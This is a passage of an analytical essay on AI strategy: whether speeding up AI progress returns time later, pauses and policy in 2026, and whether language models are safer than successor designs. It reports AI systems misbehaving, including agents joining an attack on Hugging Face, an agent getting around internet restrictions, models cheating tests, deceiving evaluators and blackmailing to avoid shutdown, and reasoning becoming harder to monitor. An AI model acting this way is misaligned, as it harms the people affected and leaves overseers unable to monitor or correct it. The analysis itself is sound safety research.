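Faster progress on agents probably buys less time later than it did in 2023. Agents were the neglected input then, but by 2026 they were central to how the leading labs did research, and developers were investing heavily in RL for agent tasks. By Christiano's reasoning, speeding up an area with that much investment should buy less time.

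He also noted the opposing view that early acceleration builds momentum and so speeds up later progress too. He thought theory and the previous ten years of AI pointed fairly strongly the other way, though he hadn't seen anyone set out the argument properly. Data since then fit his view less well. Measured progress became roughly twice as fast in 2024, and METR later found a further acceleration at Anthropic. This is some evidence against a large r, but it doesn't show that r is zero, because nobody knows how fast progress would have been without the 2023 boom.

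### The exchange with Conjecture

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues against the idea that safety researchers should help use up overhangs, because doing so can't be separated from discovering new capabilities. For instance, a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew for years that prompting a model to reason in steps improved its answers. Once the technique became widely known, labs trained models to use it. Conjecture thought the delay had slowed progress drastically, and that using up this overhang sooner would simply have made AI more capable sooner.

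Later events give both sides some support. More than four years passed between GPT-3 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, so an idea that several people had found independently stayed underused for years. But the trend sped up when labs trained models to reason at scale, which is the kind of delayed catch-up that worried Christiano.

Conjecture also argued that a small push early in an exponential trend can bring catastrophe much closer. Commenters under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* found a mistake in this argument. Suppose capability doubles every year and one discovery raises it by 10%. The field would have needed log₂(1.1) years, or about 50 days, to make the same progress without it. Ten years later, the absolute gap between the two curves is 1,024 times as large, but the faster curve is still only 50 days ahead. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind whose views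 the post also criticised, argued that compounding therefore adds nothing to the loss of time. Korzekwa, the director of AI Impacts, pointed out that the "small" push in Conjecture's chart looked like a full doubling of progress. Conjecture replied that the chart was only meant to illustrate compounding, and that people at the bottom of a curve find it hard to see how large their effect is.

The correction shows that Conjecture exaggerated the harm, but it gives Christiano's argument little support. In the exponential model, a 50-day acceleration loses 50 days and regains none later, so r is zero. The same is true of any model in which the speed of progress depends only on how capable AI already is. Time is regained only if progress also depends on processes that move at their own pace, such as building factories, training staff and raising money. Christiano made this point in the comments,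 where he guessed that making AI look a year more advanced would bring AGI only half a year closer because those other processes would still take time.

Another commenter described two extreme cases. In the first, an overhang is the only thing holding back AGI, so closing it would obviously be bad. In the second, AGI is certain to arrive in ten years, and pressing a button would produce five years of progress immediately, followed by five years with none. Pressing it would give people five extra years to study more advanced systems without bringing AGI any closer. The commenter thought real cases are rarely close enough to the second to justify closing an overhang deliberately.

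Christiano thought that faster progress had probably gone from good to bad, on balance, around the time of GPT-3. He argued that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, the world might have reached 2023's capabilities in 2018. Further scaling would then have been slower, because developers would already have made the easy improvements and be doing larger training runs, and people would have had more time to respond. In his later essay, he similarly argued that training GPT-4 for $250 million in 2012, with more researchers and a larger number of worse computers, would have reduced risk, partly because raising spending much further would have been so hard.

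Conjecture agreed that acceleration had become harmful but dated the change closer to GPT-2. It also challenged the assumption behind returned time that developers would have found the same improvements later anyway. It argued that science often fails to follow the most efficient path, and that without the attention GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew to scaling, researchers might have kept working on hand-written rules or combinations of small networks. If so, early acceleration also helped determine which kind of AI the world would build. This is hard to test, but it is a good reason to doubt high values of r for ideas that few people were pursuing. It applies much less now that the whole industry has settled on language models.

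Korzekwa also cited unpublished work by AI Impacts that compared two simple models of progress in other technologies. In the first, technology follows a trend that depends only on time, so an unusually large advance doesn't change what to expect later. Slower progress afterwards offsets all the time gained, and r is 1. In the second, advances arrive at random and add up, so a large one brings every later milestone closer and r is 0. The data favoured the second model, since a large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards.

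The dataset was small and probably incomplete, and AI Impacts had done no rigorous statistics. It also covered mostly technologies that were still improving exponentially, where people wouldn't yet expect easy gains to run short. Korzekwa's best guess was still that faster progress now leads to slower progress later. He thought the truth was probably closer to a third picture, which his team hadn't tested, in which possible advances are limited and each one leaves fewer for later.

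### Whether later time has proved more valuable

Events in 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence about v. The capable models of 2026 let safety researchers study behavior they could previously only imagine. METR could examine how hundreds of agents came to join an attack, and the UK AI Security Institute could count how often a model attacked targets outside its assignment. More time with GPT-3 would not have produced this evidence. OpenAI had already said in 2023 that its best safety work came from its most capable models.

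But some of the tools for studying models have got worse. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes a September post, *An Alien Mind*, in which Jakub Pachocki warned that developers were losing their ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra can manipulate that reasoning, and models can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. Researchers who spend a day studying Astra are therefore working with a more relevant model, but they can rely less on its written reasoning. This trend is likely to continue, which is a direct problem for the argument that time near the end is best.

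AI could also raise v by doing safety research. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If safety teams got the same help, they could do more in each later day, but the same agents also speed up capabilities research. Kahn also reports that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in, and that agents did very little high-level planning.

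Christiano had expected this. He thought AI labour would make later time both more valuable and harder to get back, and that the two effects would cancel. They cancel only if everything useful speeds up by about the same amount. Suppose an acceleration today would return half a day at the old pace. If AI makes progress 1.9 times as fast, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, the half day shrinks to about 0.26 days. Safety research that also became 1.9 times as fast would lose nothing. But for a legislature that worked no faster than before, the returned time would be worth only about 0.53 present days if v were still 2. To break even, v would have to be about 3.8.

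AI-driven research could also reduce r. The more the speed of progress depends on AI's own ability, the closer the world comes to the model in which no time is returned, unless a shortage of chips slows progress.

The formula also gives a different answer as dangerous AI gets closer. In 2023, "later" meant the period when models would be capable enough to study properly and alarming enough to make governments act. By late 2026, much of that period seems to have arrived. If a later day is now only a little more valuable than a present one, faster progress is worthwhile only if r is close to 1, which hardly anyone claims. Christiano's views have shifted accordingly. Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) reports that he thought faster AI progress might leave society less prepared but that other considerations offset this. In 2023 he thought faster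 progress was probably harmful on balance, and by November 2026 he was arguing that people should probably slow down.

OpenAI's position has shifted too. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) suggested that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. Ten months later, Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards. He thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. But he also thought the need for defensive systems was the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. Kahn calls this circular, since the proposed defense against powerful AI is more powerful AI. It isn't quite circular if defenders can use a new model before attackers get an equivalent one,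 but that requires a lead, and developers worried about their lead have a reason to race.

### Pauses and policy in 2026

Policy provides better evidence for a high v than technical research does, at least when measured by attention. In the 11 weeks after the Hugging Face attack, governments and companies took up proposals that had made no progress for years. OpenAI asked for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reports in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these on its own. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow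 pace of AI development...* (2026).

Later that month, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reports in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 29 September, President Trump and six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

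None of this yet limits how fast anyone can develop AI. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, and Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI. The two parts of Amodei's proposal that would affect the industry's overall speed need other people's agreement. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that a European law in force since July postponed the AI Act's binding duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

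The accord also gives a little support to OpenAI's old argument that coordination would be easiest if AGI came soon, because a small group of American companies agreed to it within weeks. But no Chinese developer signed, and the accord covers oversight rather than the speed of development.

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that capable models can prompt restraint that weaker ones never did. Anthropic also halted outside cyber evaluations. OpenAI said it would resume the training it stopped in September only once confident in additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026). That condition is better than a fixed date, although OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met it.

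It isn't clear how much these pauses improved safety. Just over three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest planned RL run, one of its agents got around internet restrictions during training. The August pause may have prevented worse incidents, but it evidently didn't fix the general problem of containing agents.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had weakened its formal commitment to pause. It had previously promised to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under the safety policy that took effect in February, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Leads tend to be small when competition is fierce, so the new policy is most likely to permit continued development when a race is closest. This counts heavily against assuming a high v, because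 time near the end could be extremely useful in principle but still be worth little if developers spend it racing.

Christiano's proposed pause on algorithmic progress and Pachocki's limit on perplexity would both require developers to stop when each of them has the most to gain by continuing.

### The case for pausing early

Many people would support a pause eventually but think it's too soon, because they want the most capable AI possible to help with safety research during the pause. Some also worry that the public will tolerate only a limited amount of pausing, or that an early pause will look needless and cause a backlash. These are all reasons to save the pause for when v is highest.

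People who want to pause early reply that nobody can stop at exactly the right moment. One participant in an online debate expected several rounds of international negotiation, then an agreement that would take effect two years later. If effective compute keeps growing at the 10.7-fold a year that John Crox estimated, it would rise more than a hundredfold in those two years, and a pause meant to start at the last safe moment would start long after it.

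They also argue that pausing once makes it easier to pause again. Governments would learn how to track chips and check compliance before a mistake could be catastrophic, and a working pause would show people that they can influence the technology. Others in the debate doubted this and pointed to the pandemic restrictions of 2020, after which opponents became better organised and fewer people agreed that the restrictions had been worthwhile. One participant thought an early pause was about equally likely to help or hurt the chances of a later one.

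People also disagreed about how long it would take to start a basic pause. Someone pointed out that the US government could tell the largest American labs to stop, then work out the details. They cited its controls on one of Anthropic's models in 2026 as evidence that it can act quickly. But an emergency order would require an obvious warning first, and it would leave the problem of China for later.

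Much of the disagreement comes from treating unilateral and international pauses as the same thing. A company or country that pauses alone can stop for only about as long as its lead before its rivals catch up, so it makes sense to save that time for when it is most useful. An international pause has no such limit, and waiting to negotiate one mainly adds to the risk that it comes too late. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other labs verifiably did so too. That requires a way to check what the other labs are doing, so work on verification should start early even if the pause itself comes later.

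## Whether current models are safer than their likely replacements

A pause on scaling language models would look much worse if developers used the time to switch to a more dangerous design. Some people who fear advanced AI think language models may be the safest route to it. They say these models start from human knowledge and values, reason partly in readable text, and need data centres so large that governments can see and regulate them. Developers can also build agents by combining these models with parts that people understand. How long each advantage lasts depends on whether it comes from the architecture or from how developers train and use the models.

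### Learning from human text

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes Jan Leike (2022), who led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. Leike recalls that AGI had seemed likely to come from agents that learned from scratch through reinforcement learning in games. Such agents would have pursued simple goals like survival or winning, and developers would have had to write an objective that captured human values and teach the agents how human society works. Language models, he wrote, "come preloaded with a lot of humanity's knowledge", including knowledge of what people prefer, and they don't start out pursuing goals of their own.

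A model wouldn't be safe just because it knew what people value, since con artists know that too. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like learners, gives a better reason to think current models are safer. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he points out that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. A person who sees somebody skateboarding copies them only if they want to, but a pretrained model copies without any such desire. People who act kindly in its training text usually aren't preparing to betray someone, so when the model copies their kindness, it usually isn't hiding a plan either.

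This advantage comes from training on human text, not from the transformer, so a different architecture that learned from the same text should have it too, while a transformer that learned only by playing games wouldn't. It is also easy to lose, because human text includes plenty of villains. Leike's later essay *Alignment is not solved* (2026) notes that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Anthropic's Claude that was just as capable.

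### Reasoning in readable text

A transformer passes information up through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Only the token it writes can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom for more processing, so any long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last has to pass through written text at some point. People can usually read that text because pretraining taught the model to use words roughly as they do.

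A monitor, which can be another AI model, can then check the model's written reasoning for signs such as a plan to cheat, sometimes before the model acts. It will miss some of them because a model doesn't need written steps for easy tasks and may leave out important steps on hard ones. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore measures legibility (whether people can follow the reasoning) separately from coverage (whether the text includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

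*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper whose signatories included OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, describes readable reasoning as valuable but fragile, because more RL or new architectures could take it away. OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Developers can therefore lose much of this advantage even if they keep building language models.

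### Agents built from understandable parts

Christiano's 2023 essay, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, calls language-model agents, such as the early program AutoGPT, "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems". At each step, the model does roughly what it predicts a person who understood the goal would approve of. Developers can describe the goal in words instead of reducing it to a measurable score that the agent might exploit.

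Good agent design also lets developers reach a given level of ability with weaker models. Christiano thought this would reduce the chance of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while hiding a different goal. He expected the risk to depend on the complexity of whatever developers train as a single unit, so an agent made of several simple models that pass readable instructions to each other should be safer than one huge model that does everything internally.

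This advantage comes from how developers assemble and train the system, and they can easily remove it. If they train an agent end to end, rewarding only the final result, the steps in between don't have to make sense to people. Labs have since moved a long way toward this kind of training.

In 2023 Christiano thought agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. That now looks too optimistic, since OpenAI's o3 was already copying a grader's answers when agents still failed at many things people can do. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents left readable messages that METR could study afterwards. These helped to explain what happened, but communicating readably didn't stop hundreds of agents from joining in. Christiano had acknowledged that agents might bring new risks as large as the familiar ones.

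### Large data centres

If AI needs huge data centres, governments can find out who is building it, inspect the sites, and cut off the power if necessary. This ability depends on how much computing power current methods need to learn, not on the transformer in particular, and it shrinks as the methods improve. At the pace of algorithmic progress that John Crox estimated, a training run that needs 100 megawatts today would need about 0.4 megawatts in five years. The most advanced developers will probably still have enormous sites, because they tend to use efficiency gains to train larger models, but others could match today's models at sites small enough to go unnoticed.

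Somebody who stole a trained model might not need a data centre, since running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A regulator can also know where a data centre is without knowing what the models inside are doing. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an evaluation at one of the best-known AI companies.

### The 2023 case for accelerating deep learning

In 2023, a post on the LessWrong forum used these properties to argue that people who fear extinction from AI should speed up deep learning. It compared the situation to a rocket company choosing between two engineers' proposals. One would add engines and fuel to a familiar design. The other is an "evolutionary" rocket that might fly much further, but nobody understands why it works when it does.

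The author argued that as computers improve, somebody will eventually be able to simulate evolution and discover a new kind of AI that is more capable, harder to understand and probably unfriendly. Deep learning is ahead for now, and the author considered its models easier to interpret, correct and shut down. The author also described them as passively safe, meaning they do nothing dangerous when left alone, and myopic, meaning they don't plan for the distant future. The author concluded that people should build the best deep learning models they can and use them to solve alignment before someone creates an evolved AI. This meant going "full steam ahead" on training and research, except for new kinds of general-purpose computing hardware.

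The chance that simulated evolution could produce a replacement for language models is a weak reason to rush the development of current ones. In her 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra estimated that repeating evolution would take around 10⁴¹ FLOP. Colossus 2, the largest data centre in operation, would need about seven trillion years to do that much computation. A clever search could skip most of it, but designs that people are deliberately working on are more likely to replace language models.

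The exception for hardware is also hard to maintain. One commenter suggested freezing hardware development instead, which would slow simulated evolution directly and leave more time for other approaches. The author replied that limits on hardware were fine but didn't affect whether to train the best possible transformer. That would be true if developers trained it on chips they already had, but scaling is the main reason chipmakers sell so many chips, and the same chips could run a simulation of evolution.

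Commenters also disputed the safety properties. One said that AutoGPT already wasn't passively safe and that nobody could be sure larger models would stay myopic. The author accepted that agents weaken both properties but thought developers could restore them by making an agent ask permission and consider only effects limited in space and time. These restrictions could restore them, but they would make the agent less useful. Developers have since built agents to work for hours without supervision, so customers evidently want less restricted agents.

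The same commenter called language models inscrutable, but the author thought researchers could already tell whether a model believed a statement. Researchers have made some progress in understanding models. According to *Alignment is not solved*, Anthropic looked inside its models to estimate how much their awareness of being tested affected their results. But researchers still can't reliably read a model's goals from its internal activity, and being easier to understand than a product of evolution is a low standard.

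Conjecture, the company behind the essay against using up overhangs, took almost the opposite view of language models. In replies to Christiano, its staff called the current approach one of the worse ones for safety. They would have preferred hand-written rules, or systems that divide a problem among small networks. They said a single large system that learned purely by RL and didn't use language would be worse than the current approach.

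Conjecture and Christiano both prefer systems that split a problem into parts people can follow, and both worry about one large system that learns only from rewards. They disagree partly about what to compare language models with. Hand-written rules may well be safer, but no leading lab is likely to go back to them, so that comparison is little help in judging whether the next design will be safer or riskier than language models.

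### How reinforcement learning weakens imitation

The first advantage depends entirely on a model still behaving much as people do in its training text. To illustrate how much imitation contributes, Byrnes uses made-up probabilities of a model producing a difficult proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human feedback, and 30% after RL on problems with checkable answers. The total improvement is 49.5 factors of ten, and pretraining accounts for 47 of them, or about 95%, though Byrnes puts imitation's share at 99%. In this picture, RL mostly selects among habits the model already has.

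But selection can be enough to make a model dangerous. Byrnes divides a pretrained model's behaviour into three kinds: nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and everything else, such as rudeness and nonsense. Suppose these make up 45%, 5% and 50%. Training on human feedback removes most of the third kind. The first two look the same to the person giving the feedback, so their ratio doesn't change, and they now make up about 90% and 10%. RL then rewards whatever succeeds. If betrayal and cheating succeed often enough to triple the weight of the second kind relative to the first, the second kind grows from 10% to 25%.

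The size of that last effect is a guess, and developers can influence it. Byrnes describes RL as a tradeoff in which developers get more competence by accepting more bad behaviour. They can improve the tradeoff by fixing tasks that reward cheating, but he doubts they can eliminate the bad behaviour, since an AI could do better at almost any task by secretly gathering more resources.

Results from 2025 support both his worry and the hope that developers can manage the problem. Leike writes that the first models trained with a lot of RL showed worrying signs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, o1 deceived evaluators at a high rate, and o3 lied a lot. He was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it at Anthropic. Over the next six months, though, Anthropic's models improved considerably even as the company scaled up RL. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than the models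 Anthropic released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better again. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5.

Anthropic measured this by having one AI model create tempting situations, such as an imminent shutdown that the tested model could prevent by harming people. Another model then judged the tested model's behavior. Fairly simple additions to the training data nearly eliminated one group of failures, including blackmail to avoid shutdown. Leike concedes that the method is very imperfect, and he was reporting on his own employer's models. Even so, the improvement counts against the idea that more RL must make a model worse. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, also describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned".

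The break-ins by Anthropic's models in 2026 show how limited that success was. A model that refuses to blackmail anyone can still go too far when trying to finish a task.

Leike also says developers are still working "on easy mode", because people can understand what their models produce. People will have trouble judging the work of a model that is much better than they are. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports similar views from several researchers, who find parts of alignment easier than they feared but think the hardest part hasn't been touched. Any superhuman system would raise this problem, not just a language model, but language models may behave better than other designs by the time they reach that point.

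Language models might not keep those habits. Byrnes doubts that they can reach AGI, but thinks that if they do, it will probably be through much more reinforcement learning and some way to keep learning after release. Both would reduce the influence of human text. A fair comparison would therefore be between a new design and equally capable language models, which may be much less human than today's.

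### Models that reason in internal states

Developers could let a model do long reasoning internally, without writing it down. To measure how much of this a design allows, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count the longest chain of calculations that doesn't pass through anything people can interpret. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a version that a developer can work out before training a model. For a standard transformer it is roughly

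depth = L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token within a layer, and S is the length of the text in tokens. Logarithms appear because a computer can add many numbers in pairs, so adding twice as many takes only one more round.

Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens:

| Design | Approximate opaque depth |
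|---|---|
| Original model | 5,160 |
| Ten times as wide | 6,120 |
| Twice as many layers | 10,320 |
| All 60 layers repeated four times per token | 20,640 |
| 1,000 steps of internal reasoning before writing | 5,160,000 |

Making the model ten times as wide would give it about a hundred times as many parameters but raise its opaque depth by only 19%. A thousand steps of internal reasoning would multiply that depth by a thousand. Sheffield's team found no open model with written reasoning that had an opaque depth above 17,000. Judged by opaque depth alone, scaling a standard transformer is clearly safer than switching to a model that reasons internally.

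The measure shows how much hidden reasoning a design permits, not how much a model does or whether any of it is harmful. It also counts written reasoning as interpretable even if RL has made it incomprehensible. Sheffield and colleagues accepted this so that developers could calculate the depth in advance, and they also want developers to measure monitorability directly.

The boundary between current models and their replacements is also blurry. A model that repeats its layers could be no more opaque than an ordinary one, or far more, depending on its total depth. Two passes through 60 layers, for example, give the same depth as one pass through 120. Some reporting suggests that Astra uses a looped design. Pachocki has said only that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield's team think it could still be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, which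 may have been shallower than GPT-4. Such an increase in depth might have contributed to the decline in monitorability, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

Some new designs keep most of this advantage. DiffusionGemma, from Google DeepMind, repeatedly revises a block of text instead of writing one token at a time. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) conclude that the model retains most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, but warn that later models that reason internally might not.

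A model that reasons internally could still learn from human text first, and so begin with the same human habits as current models. But people could not read its reasoning, which is one of the main ways of checking on current models. Other things being equal, it would be less safe than current models, but probably less worrying than a system that never imitated people.

### World models and brain-like learners

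Yann LeCun wants to build AI around a world model, a network that learns to predict how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. It would predict an abstract summary of the situation instead of the next word. The system would search for actions whose predicted results best satisfy the objectives its developers set. LeCun thinks developers could make it safe by including guardrails among those objectives.

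Developers of this kind of system would know where its objectives were and could change them, whereas a language model's goals, if it has any, are spread through billions of parameters. But the developers would have to write objectives that captured what people want, a problem Leike thought language models had eased. The system might learn a lot about human behaviour by watching videos, but it would use that knowledge to predict people rather than imitate them. Its plans would also be made of abstract predictions, which people couldn't easily read.

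Byrnes has a similar concern about his brain-like learner, which he expects to combine a world model with RL. He thinks it would have more in common with MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to plan its moves in board games, than with language models. He gives the example of watching a man queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but this gives them a reason to join the queue only if they already want some. Similarly, a brain-like AI could understand kindness perfectly without wanting to be kind. Its wants would come from its reward function, the code that determines what counts as success.

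Most people want to be kind, at least some of the time. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts built into the human brain's reward system, which a developer wouldn't automatically reproduce in an AI. He expects an AI without these instincts to treat people as obstacles or tools and to act friendly only while that helps it. Using human approval as the reward wouldn't solve this, because it would reward undetected bad behavior as much as good behavior.

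Such a system would also keep learning as it worked, so a safety test could soon be out of date. Byrnes doubts that a weaker, trusted AI could supervise it. If the system had spent six months planning a company, a supervisor that checked one decision in a thousand couldn't judge that decision without repeating much of the work. The data-centre advantage might disappear too, because Byrnes thinks very little hardware might be enough, as the title of his companion essay, "Brain in a box in a basement", suggests.

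Byrnes sees some reason for hope, because AI developers would write a brain-like learner's drives themselves, whereas evolution could shape human behaviour only indirectly, through drives such as hunger. He guesses that the human instincts for compassion and following norms would amount to dozens or hundreds of lines of code. Nobody knows what those lines are, and finding them is a large part of his research. If somebody found them, a brain-like learner might end up with more dependable motives than a language model, which only imitates people who have such motives.

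Ryan Greenblatt, in a reply to the essay, agreed that systems like MuZero can differ a lot from language models in how hard they are to align. But he expects many safety methods to carry over, including training on human feedback, studying a model's internals, and restricting what an untrusted model can do. He also thinks developers would probably use language models as components of such a system, which would bring back some of the imitation that Byrnes assumes is missing. Byrnes argues that human feedback works on language models because it only slightly adjusts behaviour they already have. In a brain-like learner, he says, the reward would have to produce all the behaviour from scratch, and a system trained that heavily on reward would find the flaws in the feedback.

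Byrnes seems right that a powerful agent trained without imitating humans, and with a badly chosen reward, would be more dangerous than a current language model. Leike, Christiano and Conjecture all worried about something similar. It is much less clear that the next design will be like that. Labs already have enormous amounts of human text and good language models, and they would have to choose not to use them.

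Researchers have hardly any direct evidence on these alternatives. They have built models that reason internally, but the public ones are small, and most studies of them test ability, not whether they behave well. World models exist as research prototypes, but nobody uses them as general-purpose agents. Nobody has built a brain-like learner of the kind Byrnes describes, so his case depends on theory, comparisons with people, and RL systems that mostly play games. Researchers' past expectations also give reason for caution. Researchers once prepared for agents that learned from scratch in games, and got language models instead. Christiano's hopes for language-model agents looked reasonable in 2023, when people could already try early versions, but developers undermined those hopes within about two years by changing how they trained the models.

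## Whether scaling delays or hastens a new architecture

Scaling may delay the kind of dangerous new architecture that Byrnes fears, because it keeps money and researchers on language models for as long as they improve. It may also hasten one, because it pays for data centres, trains researchers and produces AI that can do research. Both effects are probably real, and the delay could come first.

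### Who is trying to build one

Yann LeCun left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he explained the move in July 2026 and called language models a dead end. He repeated the argument in Seoul on 12 October, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*). LeCun thinks language models do well at programming and maths because these involve predictable sequences, while most of the physical world is much harder to predict. His evidence is that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

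LeCun is looking for a replacement for language models, but not because he fears them. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the attack on Hugging Face was entirely preventable and that OpenAI had designed its test environment badly.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) summarises a November 2025 interview in which he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said AI was returning to research. He expected more data, parameters and compute to keep improving models, but not to repeat the leaps of the previous decade. He thought a basic problem was that models generalise far worse than people.

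SSI has said very little about its methods. In August 2026 a partner at a firm that funds SSI called an unnamed new model the most important release of the year, and observers guessed that the model was SSI's. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported the same speculation. If SSI's first product is a language model, as that headline suggests, it may be closer to current models than Sutskever's remarks imply.

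### How scaling could delay a replacement

AI companies spend far more on language models than investors put into alternatives. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist counted 29 "neolabs", independent research companies founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion in total. That is about 3% of what Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest in 2026 alone. Some neolabs aren't looking for a new architecture. Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion of the total, has launched a tool for customising existing models.

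This comparison probably exaggerates the delay, because early work on a new design can be cheap. Byrnes thinks the path to brain-like AI depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish openly. They don't need a large data centre, so they lose little when most of the money goes to language models.

The better language models get, the more they may delay a new architecture, because a new design won't attract much funding or attention until it can do something they can't. Byrnes expects a new design to look like a niche research topic until shortly before it becomes extremely powerful. If he's right, scaling also makes a replacement harder to notice.

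The delay also depends on whether good alternatives already exist but lack funding. People argued about this online in 2025, after researchers published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which did very well on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles with only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples. One participant gave about a 75% chance that, within six months, a related design would match GPT-4's language abilities with a small fraction of its parameters. Another put the chance at 10%, and a third thought a new architecture had about a 1% chance of overtaking transformers within two years.

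The optimist thought that many designs could compete with transformers if companies invested in them, but that nobody would take the risk while transformers were still working well. The sceptics replied that none of these designs had beaten even a small version of GPT-2 at similar tasks. The organisation behind ARC-AGI then replaced the new model's architecture with a transformer and found that it did about as well, which made the optimist less confident. This is only one case, but it suggests that a lack of good alternatives may be holding back a replacement more than a lack of money.

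### How scaling could hasten one

The success of language models has also brought more money and people into AI generally. If the number of AI researchers grew tenfold while the share working on alternatives fell from 20% to 5%, two and a half times as many people would be working on alternatives. I don't know of a count that shows whether this has happened, but the funding suggests something similar.

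According to Singh, SSI has raised about $8 billion, $5 billion of it from Nvidia. Nvidia earns most of its revenue from data centres, so some of the profits from scaling language models are now paying for a possible successor. Constantin (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that LeCun was raising $1 billion for his approach in June 2026 while warning of a "big bubble explosion" at the AI labs. Without the language-model boom, investors might still have funded SSI and LeCun, but probably with less money.

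Some ideas also need very large models to test. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), Gwern proposes training networks far too large for their data, in relatively few steps, with very large adjustments at each one. Such a network might do badly until late in training, then generalise as well as a person. Testing this would take models with trillions of parameters, which only a company that had already scaled could afford. Gwern rates the idea "unlikely", but a proposal like this could go untested for years if nobody built large clusters.

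Holding back scaling could also hasten a new architecture. Byrnes worries that campaigns against language models help researchers working on other designs, since those researchers can present their work as the safer option. A cap on large training runs wouldn't affect their small experiments, and might lead other researchers to join them.

### AI that does AI research

Scaling could also hasten a new architecture by producing AI that helps find one. Kahn reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, while researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. By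 March 2028, it wants to have an automated researcher that needs less supervision.

The amount of code at Anthropic was still rising exponentially in October, according to Zvi's *AI #190*. Zvi's *AI #193* reports that the company later warned, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Investors are also backing companies focused on self-improving AI. One, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised $650 million, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*.

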